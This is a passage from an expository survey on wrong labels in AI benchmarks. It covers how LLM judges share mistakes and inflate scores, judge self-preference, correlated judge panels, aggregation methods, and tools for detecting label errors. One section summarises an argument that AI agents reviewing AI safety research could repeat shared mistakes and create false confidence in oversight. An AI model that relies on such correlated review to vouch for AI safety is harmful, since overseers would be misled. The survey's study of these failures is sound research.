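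Agreement between models from different companies is open to the same doubt. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found that GPT models and the two smaller of three Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. Either the models share misconceptions or some of the answer keys are wrong, and only someone who works out the answers can tell which. In the word-sense benchmark described earlier, many of the leading language models' apparent mistakes were correct answers.

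By contrast, it is suspicious when one model agrees with wrong labels that similar models reject. Land (2026) found such a case in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* among reward models, which developers train to score other models' replies. One leading reward model agreed with 78% of the labels that Land's method had flagged as errors, compared with 38% for its peers. Land suspects that the model had seen the benchmark's labels in training or that its developers had tuned it too closely to the benchmark.

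### What shared mistakes do to a judge's scores

Suppose that the judge answers each question itself and accepts any answer that matches its own. It then gives a model credit in two situations: when both are right, and when both are wrong in the same way. If $s$ is the probability that they give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, then

$$\text{judged accuracy}=P(\text{both right})+P(\text{both wrong})\times s.$$

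When another model grades the answers, the score is given-label accuracy with the judge as the labeller. In the table, a judge that is 80% accurate, with $s=0.6$, grades one model that is 60% accurate and another that is 90% accurate. The last row shows the accuracy the judge would measure if all errors were independent and each question had four options.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
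| True accuracy | 60% | 90% |
| Both right | 58% | 78% |
| Both wrong | 18% | 8% |
| Judged accuracy | 68.8% | 82.8% |
| Judged accuracy with independent errors | 50.7% | 72.7% |

The judge overrates the weaker model by 8.8 points and underrates the stronger one by 7.2, so a true gap of 30 points shrinks to 14. If the errors were independent, the judge would underrate both models and the measured gap would be 22 points. The weaker model's score is therefore inflated entirely because of shared mistakes.

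Subtracting the true accuracy from the judged accuracy shows where the distortion arises:

$$\text{inflation}=s\,P(\text{both wrong})-P(\text{model right, judge wrong}).$$

Both terms concern only the questions that the judge gets wrong, where a model earns a point for repeating the judge's mistake and nothing for the right answer. With $s=0.6$, the judge overrates any model that answers fewer than 37.5% of these questions correctly. The weaker model in the example answers 10% of them correctly and the stronger one 60%. If a stronger model learns the right answer to a question where it used to repeat the judge's mistake, its score falls. Training against the judge would therefore discourage the improvement.

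Kim and colleagues found the same pattern in the leaderboard data. They used the most accurate model from each developer or model family as a judge and treated its answers as the answer key. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself and underrated more accurate ones. Judges often overrated models from their own developer the most. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each pairing of judge and model against correct labels, because one correction per judge would not fit all the models it grades.

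However, these judges only compared the chosen option with their own, without reading a worked solution. A judge that reads one may notice a mistake it would have made itself, or a persuasive solution may lead it to abandon a correct answer.

### Do judges favour models that resemble them?

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested judges that read written answers. They first needed a measure of similarity that does not rise merely because two models are both accurate. Their measure, chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), starts with how often two models would agree if each drew its answers at random from its own probabilities. If model 1 gives option $o$ of question $x$ the probability $p_1(o\mid x)$, the observed agreement over $n$ questions is

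$$c_{\text{obs}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_x\sum_o p_1(o\mid x)\,p_2(o\mid x).$$

The next step is to calculate how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree. Let $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ be the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and let each question have $m$ options. Then

$$c_{\text{exp}}=\bar p_1\bar p_2+\frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{m-1},\qquad \text{CAPA}=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

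CAPA is 0 if two models agree no more than unrelated models would, and 1 if they always agree with full confidence. In the worked example, if every model puts all its probability on one option, the observed agreement equals the judged accuracy. The judge's CAPA with the weaker model is then $(0.688-0.507)/(1-0.507)$, or 0.37, and its CAPA with the stronger model is also 0.37. The judge is equally similar to both models but overrates one and underrates the other, so a study of favouritism must also account for the models' accuracy.

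Goel and colleagues had nine judges grade 39 models on 8,707 difficult questions. The models answered each question twice, once by choosing an option and once in their own words. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure similarity and accuracy, and the judges marked the written answers right or wrong without seeing the correct answers. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, accepted 71% of the written answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B, which had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version. It accepted 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, which had scored 51%.

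The correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the score the judge gave it averaged 0.84. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, and remained statistically significant for all nine. This is good evidence that judges overrate models like themselves, but the control is imperfect. A model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions may differ from its accuracy in writing, and some of the apparent favouritism could reflect that difference. Goel and colleagues also point out that they have shown only a correlation. To establish a cause, they would have to make a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable.

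Similarity between models also affects training. Goel and colleagues repeated the weak-to-strong experiments described earlier with 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. The more a student's errors resembled its supervisor's before training, the less it gained from the supervisor's labels (a correlation of −0.85, or −0.35 after allowing for the gap in accuracy between them). A supervisor with different strengths can correct mistakes that a similar supervisor would tend to confirm.

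Goel and colleagues looked at questions that the supervisor answered correctly but that the student got wrong after training on correct labels. When trained on the supervisor's labels instead, the student got 42.2% of these right. They conclude that it had acquired knowledge from the supervisor. Some of those answers may have been luck, because two training runs of the same model will differ on borderline questions.

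They also compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. If that continues, judges will become more accurate but less able to catch the errors that remain.

### Is it the mistake or the style?

A judge model may accept a wrong answer because it would make the same mistake, or because the answer resembles its own writing style. Researchers call a judge's tendency to favour its own answers self-preference. Rewriting all the answers in a neutral style could remove the stylistic preference, but it would not correct a shared mistake.

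Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separate the judge's authorship from its inability to recognise a wrong answer. Earlier studies had counted how often a judge preferred its own wrong answer to another model's better one. Roytburg and colleagues repeat each comparison with a third model's answer in place of the judge's own, choosing one that is also wrong. If $v(o)$ is the probability that the judge votes for answer $o$ over the better one, self-preference is

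$$v(\text{own wrong answer})-v(\text{another model's wrong answer}).$$

For example, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average vote of 62.0% on a general knowledge test, and its votes for other models' wrong answers were 19.3 points lower. It therefore gave other models' mistakes most of the support it gave its own. On mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B voted for its own wrong answers 32.9% of the time and for other models' wrong answers slightly more often.

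Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the self-preference measured by the older method remained. The results were similar when the researchers used only third models that had given the same wrong answer as the judge. Most of what earlier studies called self-preference therefore seems to be ordinary error, which can benefit any model that makes the same mistake. About half of the combinations of judge and task still showed a significant preference, most consistently for the Qwen models.

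The control may remove too much, because other language models often write like the judge, and a judge that likes its own style will also favour some of the substitutes. The 10.4% is therefore better read as the advantage of being the author than as the full effect of style. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) tests style more directly. It subtracted an independent estimate of each answer's quality from the judge's score, and found that giving all the answers a uniform style reduced self-preference.

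Raw scores don't reliably show either effect. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), the judge Kimi K2.6 gave its own work an average of 4.88 and other models' work 3.79, while a Qwen judge gave its own work 3.75 and others' 4.65. A judge might rate its own work higher because it is better. The apparent self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for differences in quality.

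### Why a panel of judges adds little

If one judge has blind spots, the obvious remedy is to use several and take a majority vote. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven developers. If each of $k$ judges has errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and every pair of judges has a correlation of $\bar\phi$, the variance of their average error is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\,\big(1+(k-1)\bar\phi\big).$$

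With $n$ independent judges it would be $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that would be as useful as the panel:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}.$$

On a test of natural language inference, the average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to $9/(1+8\times0.391)$, or 2.18, independent votes. Even an unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would be equivalent to only $1/0.391$, or about 2.6.

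Kohli compared the panel with its best member and with a simulated panel whose members had the same error rates but erred independently. The first three tests covered natural language inference, with 100 human labels for each item. In the fourth, the judge picked the better of two chatbot replies.

| Test | Panel of nine | Best single judge | Simulated independent panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
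| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 MNLI items, and on 29 of those they all gave the same wrong label. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one item. Unanimity is therefore much weaker evidence that a label is correct than it seems. When the nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges.

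The comparison is biased toward the best judge, because Kohli used the correct answers to identify it. People also disagree on many of the items, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings. But ambiguity can't explain all of the overlap, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed.

Asking one judge repeatedly doesn't solve the problem either. In Ding's study, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time for 77% of its results on a graduate-level science test, and 48% of those majority answers were wrong.

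### Judges from different families and of different kinds

Kohli found an average correlation of about 0.44 between judges from the same developer and 0.39 between judges from different ones. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why such a difference has little effect. If two judges wrongly accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the share of false claims that both accept is

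$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

If two judges each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both will accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while lowering both error rates to 10% and keeping the correlation at 0.36 reduces it to 4.2%. A more accurate pair of judges from the same family can therefore be safer than a more diverse but less accurate pair.

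Gorbett and colleagues tested this on 15 models with simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to predict whether a claim is true. Pairing models from different families reduced the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

A judge with a different design might have different blind spots. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a study first run in September 2026, tested this by comparing Jev, a model that gives a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no text, with three language models that reason before they answer. The comparison used 5,003 pairs of a submission and a grading criterion.

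The researchers took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven sets of graded work, 84 in all. The three language models repeated Jev's wrong verdict in 242 of 252 cases (96.0%). To allow for habits such as harsh marking, the researchers calculated how often each language model gave the same wrong verdict on other submissions with the same criterion and human label. Based on that rate, they expected the models to repeat Jev's verdict in 50.3% of cases. The result was similar for Perplexity's Decider, a second model of Jev's kind (86.5% against an expected 47.9%).

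The most confident errors may be an extreme case, because other judges will probably give the same wrong verdict when one judge is very confident in it. Across all of Jev's errors, the repetition rate exceeded the predicted rate by 19 to 34 points on six of the seven sets and by 9 on the seventh. The human labels are another weakness. Of the 72 confident errors on work that several people had graded, 62 were on items where those people disagreed. The human graders may also have followed conventions that the judges never saw. Some of the verdicts that the judges agreed on may therefore be reasonable, even though they differ from the label.

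The overlap still limits how accurate a combination of judges can be. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated a system in which Jev passes its uncertain cases to a language model. Even when they used the answers to choose the cut-off, the system was at most 2.7 points more accurate than the best single judge. It did save money, because Jev could handle many cases alone.

### Can better aggregation recover the truth?

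Majority voting treats every judge as independent, so a method that models the correlation should do better. Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, describe each judge's score as the result of the answer's true quality and of other influences that several judges share, such as its length. They start with $\Theta$, the inverse of the covariance matrix of the judges' scores, and split it into two parts:

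$$\Theta=S-L.$$

The matrix $S$ describes direct links between particular judges, and $L$ describes hidden factors that affect many of them. The simpler version of the method treats the strongest hidden factor as quality and weights each judge according to how closely its scores follow that factor.

Weighting judges unequally can cancel a shared bias, even when their errors are strongly correlated, if someone knows how strongly the bias affects each judge. Suppose judge A's score is the true quality plus a bonus for length, and judge B's is the true quality plus twice that bonus. Their errors are perfectly correlated, so they count as one vote in Kohli's formula. Yet doubling A's score and subtracting B's gives the true quality exactly. Kohli is therefore wrong to suggest that no weighting scheme could extract more information than the effective votes contain, because the formula describes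 an equally weighted average.

Zhao and colleagues report that CARE reduces error by up to 26.8%, but that figure compares it with majority voting on one dataset. On the same dataset, the reduction is about 9% compared with averaging the scores. Across six datasets of numerical scores, CARE reduced error by 5% to 25% compared with whichever of the two simple methods did better.

The results for yes-or-no verdicts and preferences are less consistent. The simpler version of CARE did worse than majority voting on three of six datasets, including one where it scored 54.3% and majority voting scored 62.6%. The more elaborate version, which also models how groups of judges vary together, beat majority voting on all six. CARE's main results don't include the best single judge as a baseline, though that baseline beat every reliable method on three of Kohli's four tests. CARE's judges were small models,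 with at most 14 billion parameters, and may have made more varied errors than Kohli's.

Kohli tried several older methods, and the best stable one closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and the simulated independent one. A method that weights judges by the correlations between their errors closed 20.6% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than majority voting on AlphaNLI, even though it used correct labels to set the weights. Kohli did not test CARE. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) models the links between individual judges so that their agreement isn't treated as independent.

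The main difficulty is deciding which of the influences shared by the judges is quality. If most judges respond more strongly to length than to quality, the simpler version of CARE will use length as its measure of quality and score longer answers higher. As with flawed labels in general, no one can detect this error from the scores alone. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings when it is doubtful that quality is the strongest shared influence.

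Reply length may be one such shared influence. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), model judges' ratings of a reply's wordiness correlated at 0.87 with its length, compared with 0.44 for human ratings. This suggests that the judges relied on length more than people did, though that isn't clearly a mistake, since wordiness should depend partly on length. Adding more judges of the same kind would not reduce this reliance.

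### AI review of AI research

The same concern applies when AI systems carry out and review research. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, consider a plan in which AI agents do much of the research on whether the next generation of AI is safe. The developers would combine many such studies into one estimate of the risk. They argue that this estimate could be badly wrong even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone.

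Their argument has two main steps. First, safety research involves judgements that people often get wrong, such as how much a test on a small model shows about a larger one. Agents trained to win human approval will tend to make the mistakes that human reviewers miss. Second, agents that share weights, training data and training methods will tend to make the same mistakes across many studies. Another agent of the same kind may overlook these mistakes too, and many studies that agree will then create false confidence.

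They give the example of ten papers that depend on the same unproven assumption. As a numerical illustration, suppose the odds that the new system is dangerous start at even and each paper halves them. If the papers are independent, the probability of danger falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared assumption is false, in which case the papers show nothing. The probability is then about 5%, or 50 times as high, even though every paper reports its results correctly.

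Bowkis and colleagues present an argument, not an experiment. The studies of judges support the premise that different models make the same mistakes, but those studies mostly used short questions with a fixed set of answers. Reviewing research may be easier in some ways, because a reviewer can rerun code or check a proof, and harder in others, because the right conclusion may be unknown. Bowkis and colleagues propose testing AI agents on completed research projects whose results are known but too recent to appear in the agents' training data.

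## How are wrong labels found?

Having several people relabel a whole dataset is an expensive way to find wrong labels. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, paid 1.5 cents per judgement for a dataset of about two million online comments with seven label categories. Zhu, Wang and colleagues put the cost of ten judgements per label at about two million dollars in *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility* (2023). Developers therefore usually have a program rank the labels by how suspicious they look, and people check only the top of the list.

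Most programs that look for wrong labels compare each label with the predictions of a model trained on the same labels. They differ in which predictions they collect, how they measure disagreement with the label, and how they combine the measurements (*Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, 2025).

### Confident learning

The 2021 audit of ten test sets used confident learning. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, describe it roughly as follows:

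1. Divide the dataset into four parts. Train a model on three of them and have it give class probabilities to the items in the fourth, then repeat until every item has probabilities from a model that never saw its label. These are called out-of-sample probabilities.
2. For each class $j$, calculate a threshold $t_j$, which is the average probability of $j$ among the items labelled $j$.
3. Count an item as truly belonging to class $j$ if its probability of $j$ reaches $t_j$. If several classes qualify, choose the most probable one. If none does, leave the item out.
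4. Put the counts in a table of given labels against probable true labels, and scale each row to the number of items with that given label. The cells where the two labels differ add up to the estimated number of errors.
5. Rank the items by margin, which is the probability of the given label minus the highest probability of any other. Flag as many of the lowest as the estimate suggests.

Here is the procedure for eight photographs of dogs and foxes:

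| Photograph | Given label | Probability of dog | Probability of fox | Counted as | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Dog | 0.95 | 0.05 | Dog | 0.90 |
| B | Dog | 0.90 | 0.10 | Dog | 0.80 |
| C | Dog | 0.90 | 0.10 | Dog | 0.80 |
| D | Dog | 0.65 | 0.35 | Left out | 0.30 |
| E | Dog | 0.10 | 0.90 | Fox | −0.80 |
| F | Fox | 0.10 | 0.90 | Fox | 0.80 |
| G | Fox | 0.15 | 0.85 | Fox | 0.70 |
| H | Fox | 0.80 | 0.20 | Dog | −0.60 |

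The threshold is 0.70 for dogs and 0.65 for foxes. Of the five photographs labelled "dog", three count as dogs and one as a fox, so scaling the row's total from four to five gives 1.25 errors. The "fox" row adds one more, which brings the estimate to 2.25 errors. The method flags E and H.

Separate thresholds help when a model is more confident about one class than another. If it was trained on few foxes and gives even clear ones a probability of only 0.5, the fox threshold is lower, and a mislabelled fox can still reach it.

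Northcutt and colleagues prove that the method finds all the wrong labels and no others under certain conditions, mainly that errors depend only on the true class, that the model's probabilities are accurate, and that correct labels are more common than any particular confusion between classes.

### How much the 2021 audit found and missed

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, crowdworkers confirmed an average of 51% of the flagged errors they checked. The rate ranged from 15 of 100 for handwritten digits to 275 of 307 for audio clips. Even at a 51% rate, flagging saves much work, since people had to check only about one in nine of the ImageNet photographs.

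The expert review of ImageNet photographs described earlier suggests that the search had found fewer than a third of the wrong labels. The experts judged 41.4% of the flagged labels wrong and 16.0% of the unflagged ones, so a flagged label was 2.6 times as likely to be wrong. But 89% of the photographs were unflagged, and errors among them would amount to about 14% of the whole collection. Adding these raised the estimated error rate from 6% to about 20%.

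The 20% figure uses a broad definition of error. In more than half of the unflagged cases, the experts thought both the given label and the model's alternative fitted the photograph. If only labels with one clear replacement count, the error rate was the 3.2% mentioned earlier among unflagged photographs and 17.7% among flagged ones. This may be why Volkov and colleagues found a lower error rate, about 12%, when they later relabelled the same photographs.

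### Why a consistent error escapes

Out-of-sample probabilities, like held-out test sets, guard against memorised errors but not against an error that recurs throughout the dataset.

Suppose 10,000 answers are divided equally into correct short, correct long, wrong short and wrong long ones. The lenient grader passes 20% of all wrong answers, and the grader that favours long answers passes 40% of the wrong long ones, so each gives 1,000 wrong labels. Suppose also that the detector's probabilities are as accurate as its information allows.

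| Grader | What the detector can recognise | Estimated errors | Flagged labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | Correctness and length | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Favours long answers | Correctness and length | 0 | 0 |
| Favours long answers | Length only | 4,000 | 0 |

With the lenient grader, each wrong answer has an 80% chance of failing, which meets the detector's 80% threshold for "fail". The detector therefore flags every wrong answer that passed.

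With the grader that favours long answers, a wrong long answer has a 0.6 probability of failing. The threshold for "fail" is an average, which wrong short answers raise to 0.85 because they always fail. None of the wrong long answers that passed reaches this threshold, so the estimated number of errors is zero.

If the detector can recognise only length, it learns that 70% of long answers and 50% of short ones pass. It then treats the labels on long answers that failed and short answers that passed as errors, although the grader was right about all 4,000 of them.

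In the middle case, the ranking is more useful than the estimate. The 1,000 wrong labels have a margin of −0.2, the lowest in the dataset, so reviewers who read down the list regardless of the estimate would find them. But if the grader passed 60% of wrong long answers, the wrong labels would have a margin of +0.2, and the 1,000 wrong long answers that the grader correctly failed would rank lowest. If the grader passed every wrong answer with a numbered list, the detector would assign those passes the same confidence as the correct ones. The errors a model gains most from copying are therefore the hardest for this kind of detector to find.

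*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) reports correlated label errors in a collection of 400,000 labelled documents. Nobody had properly defined the boundaries between its categories, so the same mistakes recurred in the training, validation and test data. A model trained on the labels learned these mistakes and gave the wrong labels high confidence. The audit concludes that only human review could establish the error rate.

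### Training loss and neighbouring items

Another approach uses the training loss, the penalty $-\log q_{\tilde y}(x)$ introduced earlier. Networks usually learn common patterns before they memorise exceptions, so a wrong label tends to keep a high loss for longer. In *Loss Knows Best*, Alwis, Chandra and colleagues (2026) save a copy of a model after each pass through its training videos. Then, for each frame in other videos, they average the loss over all the copies.

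One test of the method used recordings of gallbladder operations with errors inserted into the labels. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong label looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. It was 0.92 for segments labelled with the wrong phase of the operation and 0.785 when two phases were swapped. A network that saw only one frame at a time did little better than chance on the swapped phases, because a detector can find only errors that conflict with something it can recognise.

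Alwis and colleagues warn that rare or ambiguous scenes can also have a high loss. Their main tests put errors only in the videos under review, but the loss falls when the training labels contain the same mistakes. A wrong answer that passes has a loss of 1.61 under the lenient grader and 0.92 under the grader that favours long answers. If a numbered list guarantees a pass, the loss is zero.

Neighbour methods instead compare each item's label with the labels of similar items. They represent each item as a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar items lie close together. Zhu and colleagues assume that close neighbours have the same true class. They applied the method to 11 datasets for training language models to avoid harmful content, and it marked an average of 6.16% of labels as wrong. One was the label "unsafe" on a chatbot's reply that "You cannot legally hack Amazon to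 get free books". People did not check all of the marked labels, so the true error rate may differ.

If wrong long answers with lists lie close together and the grader passes most of them, neighbour voting will confirm the mistake and may also overturn the few right verdicts in the group. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found in *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels* that neighbour voting could make labels worse. A Qwen language model had sorted questions from Yahoo! Answers into ten topics and got 40.0% wrong, and neighbour voting raised the error rate to 48.4%. Voting helped with some other datasets, such as pictures of clothing, where the error rate fell from 30.1% to 26.4%.

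Their own method, CANOLA, estimates how often each class receives each wrong label and trains a model with those rates built in, much like the loss correction described earlier. Once training has settled, it moves each label part of the way towards the model's prediction:

$$\text{new label}=\alpha\times\text{prediction}+(1-\alpha)\times\text{old label}.$$

The labels here are probabilities, and $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. The program then repeats the whole process. Across five datasets labelled by language models, this reduced the average error rate from about 40% to 32%. The error rate fell from 35.9% to 21.2% for aerial photographs, but only from 40.0% to 35.9% for the Yahoo! questions.

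About four-fifths of the errors therefore remained. CANOLA uses embeddings that other models learned from separate data, but it learns the classes from the flawed labels. It also assumes the same error rates for every item in a class, so it is probably least effective against mistakes that depend on an item's content.

### Labels that the model has already memorised

Sometimes an auditor has a finished model and its training data but can't train another model. The finished model may already have memorised even the random errors in the labels. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) looked for a trace of these errors that survives memorisation. They used a set of crowdworkers' labels for CIFAR-10 photographs in which 39.4% of the audited labels were wrong. The table gives the share of labels each method counted as wrong.

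| Method | After 2 passes through the data | After 40 passes |
|---|---|---|
| The model's prediction differs from the label | 39.5% | 0.6% |
| Most of the ten nearest neighbours have another label | 45.0% | 9.0% |
| Li and colleagues' gradient method | 38.8% | 28.9% |

Their method uses the gradient, which records how each of the model's parameters would have to change for the model to fit a label better. Memorising a label shrinks the gradient but doesn't erase its pattern. Li and colleagues therefore divide out the size:

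$$g'_i(y)=\frac{|g_i(y)|}{\lVert g_i(y)\rVert_1},$$

where $g_i(y)$ is the gradient for item $i$ with label $y$. A cat labelled "dog" has a pattern that fits neither the typical dog nor the typical cat. If the program changes the label to "cat", the pattern matches the other cats. The program flags an item when its pattern fits better with the nearest alternative label than with the given one.

After 40 passes, this method found 72% of the wrong labels, and 97% of its flags were right. When the researchers moved 40% of the labels in each affected class to one similar class, about 95% of its flags were right, compared with 77% and 56% for confident learning on two datasets.

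However, most of the wrong labels it missed were confusions between similar classes. On crowdworkers' labels for CIFAR-100, it found 54% of the errors that put an image in an unrelated group of classes, but only 28% of those that confused classes within a group. Different people are likely to make the same mistake on similar classes, so a model can learn and reproduce these errors most easily.

### Detectors with outside knowledge

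A detector that learned the task from other data is more likely to notice a consistent error. In *Working with Label Errors in NLP* (2022), Chong, Hong and Manning took language models that had already learned from large amounts of text and trained them further on a labelled dataset. The labels with the highest loss were often wrong, and these models found errors more effectively than models without the earlier training.

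The detector, which flags labels with a high loss, worked less well on realistic mistakes than on random ones. Chong and colleagues took realistic mistakes from cases where crowdworkers had disagreed, such as treating "advice" as the verb "advise". These mistakes had a lower loss than random ones, and models began to reproduce them when only 5–15% of the training labels were wrong, so further training on those labels had taught the detector some of the mistakes it was meant to find.

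Even so, checking the high-loss labels was useful. The researchers trained 25 versions of a film-review classifier and chose the one that scored best on the validation labels, 5% of which were wrong. Its true accuracy was 94.2%, the tenth best of the 25. After rechecking the high-loss validation labels, they chose again in the same way and got the fourth best version, with a true accuracy of 95.1%.

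Newer language models can find wrong labels without being trained on them. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2025) asked four models whether a text was consistent with its source. They gave each model four differently worded prompts and averaged the probabilities. Two of the researchers then reviewed every item where the models' answer differed from the dataset's label, without seeing the answer or the label.

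| Dataset | Models disagreed with the label | Label was wrong | Disagreements due to a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM (summaries) | 39.4% | 16.9% | 43% |
| BEGIN (dialogue) | 34.4% | 21.2% | 62% |
| VitaminC (fact checking) | 17.5% | 8.1% | 46% |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 22.5% | 6.2% | 28% |

When the models disagreed with a label, the label was right more often in three of the four datasets. But when the models' confidence was above 95%, more than two-thirds of the disagreements came from wrong labels. Removing or reversing the flagged labels in the training data improved other models by up to 4%.

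Nahum and colleagues also report that language models score up to 15% higher on the corrected labels. The combined verdict of the four models was bound to score somewhat higher, because the researchers changed labels only where that verdict disagreed with the original label. They kept the original label wherever the models agreed with it, so any mistake the models shared with the original labeller remained.

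Mistakes that a model shares with the labeller can make it look better after the labels are cleaned than before. Suppose that 10% of the labels are wrong, and that a language model repeats 60% of the labeller's mistakes and makes no others. Its true accuracy is 94%, but it scores 96% against the labels. If experts then correctly settle every case where the model and the label disagree, the model scores 100%, even though 6% of the labels are still wrong.

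A language model used to detect wrong labels is most likely to share the labeller's errors when a related model wrote the labels, when the detector saw the dataset's labels during training, or when people and models share a preference, for example for long answers. Using a detector from another model family helps mainly with the first case, and only partly, because models from different companies make many of the same mistakes.

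### Going back to experts

Independent experts can find errors that a model and the original labeller share, but they work slowly. In the 2021 audit, they spent an average of 67 seconds on each ImageNet photograph, compared with 5 seconds for crowdworkers. At that speed, one expert would need about 930 hours to check all 50,000 photographs. At least two experts saw each photograph, and they initially agreed on only 77%.

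Advanced physics problems take longer to check, and fewer people can check them. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) matched problems from six benchmarks with faculty members and graduate researchers in the relevant subfields. They had enough experts for only 56 of the 70 problems in one benchmark, CritPt.

The experts separated real mistakes by the model from faulty questions or answer keys and from grading mistakes. In one case, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave the tension in a rope as $P/(3\sqrt6)$, and the answer key gave $\sqrt6P/18$. The two expressions are equal, but the grading program gave the model's answer no credit. On three benchmarks drawn from public exercises and exams, the experts traced 148 of the 152 apparent failures they reviewed to the benchmark or its grading. On the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test written by specialists,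 GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%, although the number of questions also fell from 202 to 116.

For four of the benchmarks, the experts looked only at questions on which every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol had been marked wrong, so they could find cases where a faulty key had lowered the model's score, but not cases where the model had gained points by matching a faulty key. On CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 condensed matter problems, the experts fixed 29 questions or answers and removed one.

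A strong model's disagreements with the labels are still a good place to start looking for wrong labels. Suppose 6% of the labels in a yes-or-no task are wrong, and a model's mistakes are unrelated to the labeller's. If the model is wrong 30% of the time, only about 13% of its disagreements with the labels are due to wrong labels. If it is wrong 2% of the time, about 76% are.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) initially contained wrong labels among its 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a leading expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first appeared to have failed several of them. When the experts who had supplied the problems rechecked their solutions, they found subtle errors, and in every such case the corrected solution agreed with Astra's. Astra's final score with web access was 49 out of 50.

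The answers were numbers that are hard to guess, so a model would rarely match a wrong one by luck. It could still match one by making the same mistake as the expert, such as misapplying a formula from an earlier paper. Chandra and colleagues also note that some experts had used AI tools to solve their problems, which makes a shared mistake more likely. A review that starts from a model's failures would miss such errors. To find them, the experts would also have to check a random sample of the answers that matched the key, as the ImageNet reviewers did with photographs their algorithm had not flagged.

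## How can one tell whether a score reflects the task or the errors?

Whether a model gained from wrong labels depends on where its own mistakes fall, so a list of the wrong labels isn't enough to tell. Developers have to test the model or its score as a whole, and most of these tests require at least some labels they can trust.

### Baselines that see only part of the input

The length rule discussed earlier beat the majority-class baseline by 20 points without any ability at the task. A better baseline is a model that sees only the suspected cue, or only a part of the input that should not be enough to give the answer. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, describe how to build the second kind:

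1. Choose which part of the input to keep.
2. Cut every training and test example down to that part.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the shortened examples.
4. Test it on the shortened test set.

In natural language inference, researchers usually delete the premise and keep the hypothesis. The correct label depends on whether the hypothesis follows from the premise or contradicts it, so a model that sees only the hypothesis should do little better than guess. On SNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs with three possible labels, the hypothesis-only model of Feng and colleagues scored 70.1%, compared with 88.3% for a model that saw both sentences.

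A high score like this shows that a model can predict the labels without doing the task. The labels can still be correct, for example if crowdworkers use the same few words whenever they write a contradiction. The score also doesn't prove that the full model uses the same pattern. As with the length rule, rescoring the baseline on corrected labels shows how much of its lead came from label errors.

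A low score is easier to misread. Feng and colleagues built a dataset with one code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis. A with B means entailment, A with F means contradiction, A with D means neutral, and so on. Each code word appears equally often with all three labels, so a baseline given only one sentence can only guess. A model given both sentences can determine every label from the code words without understanding either sentence.

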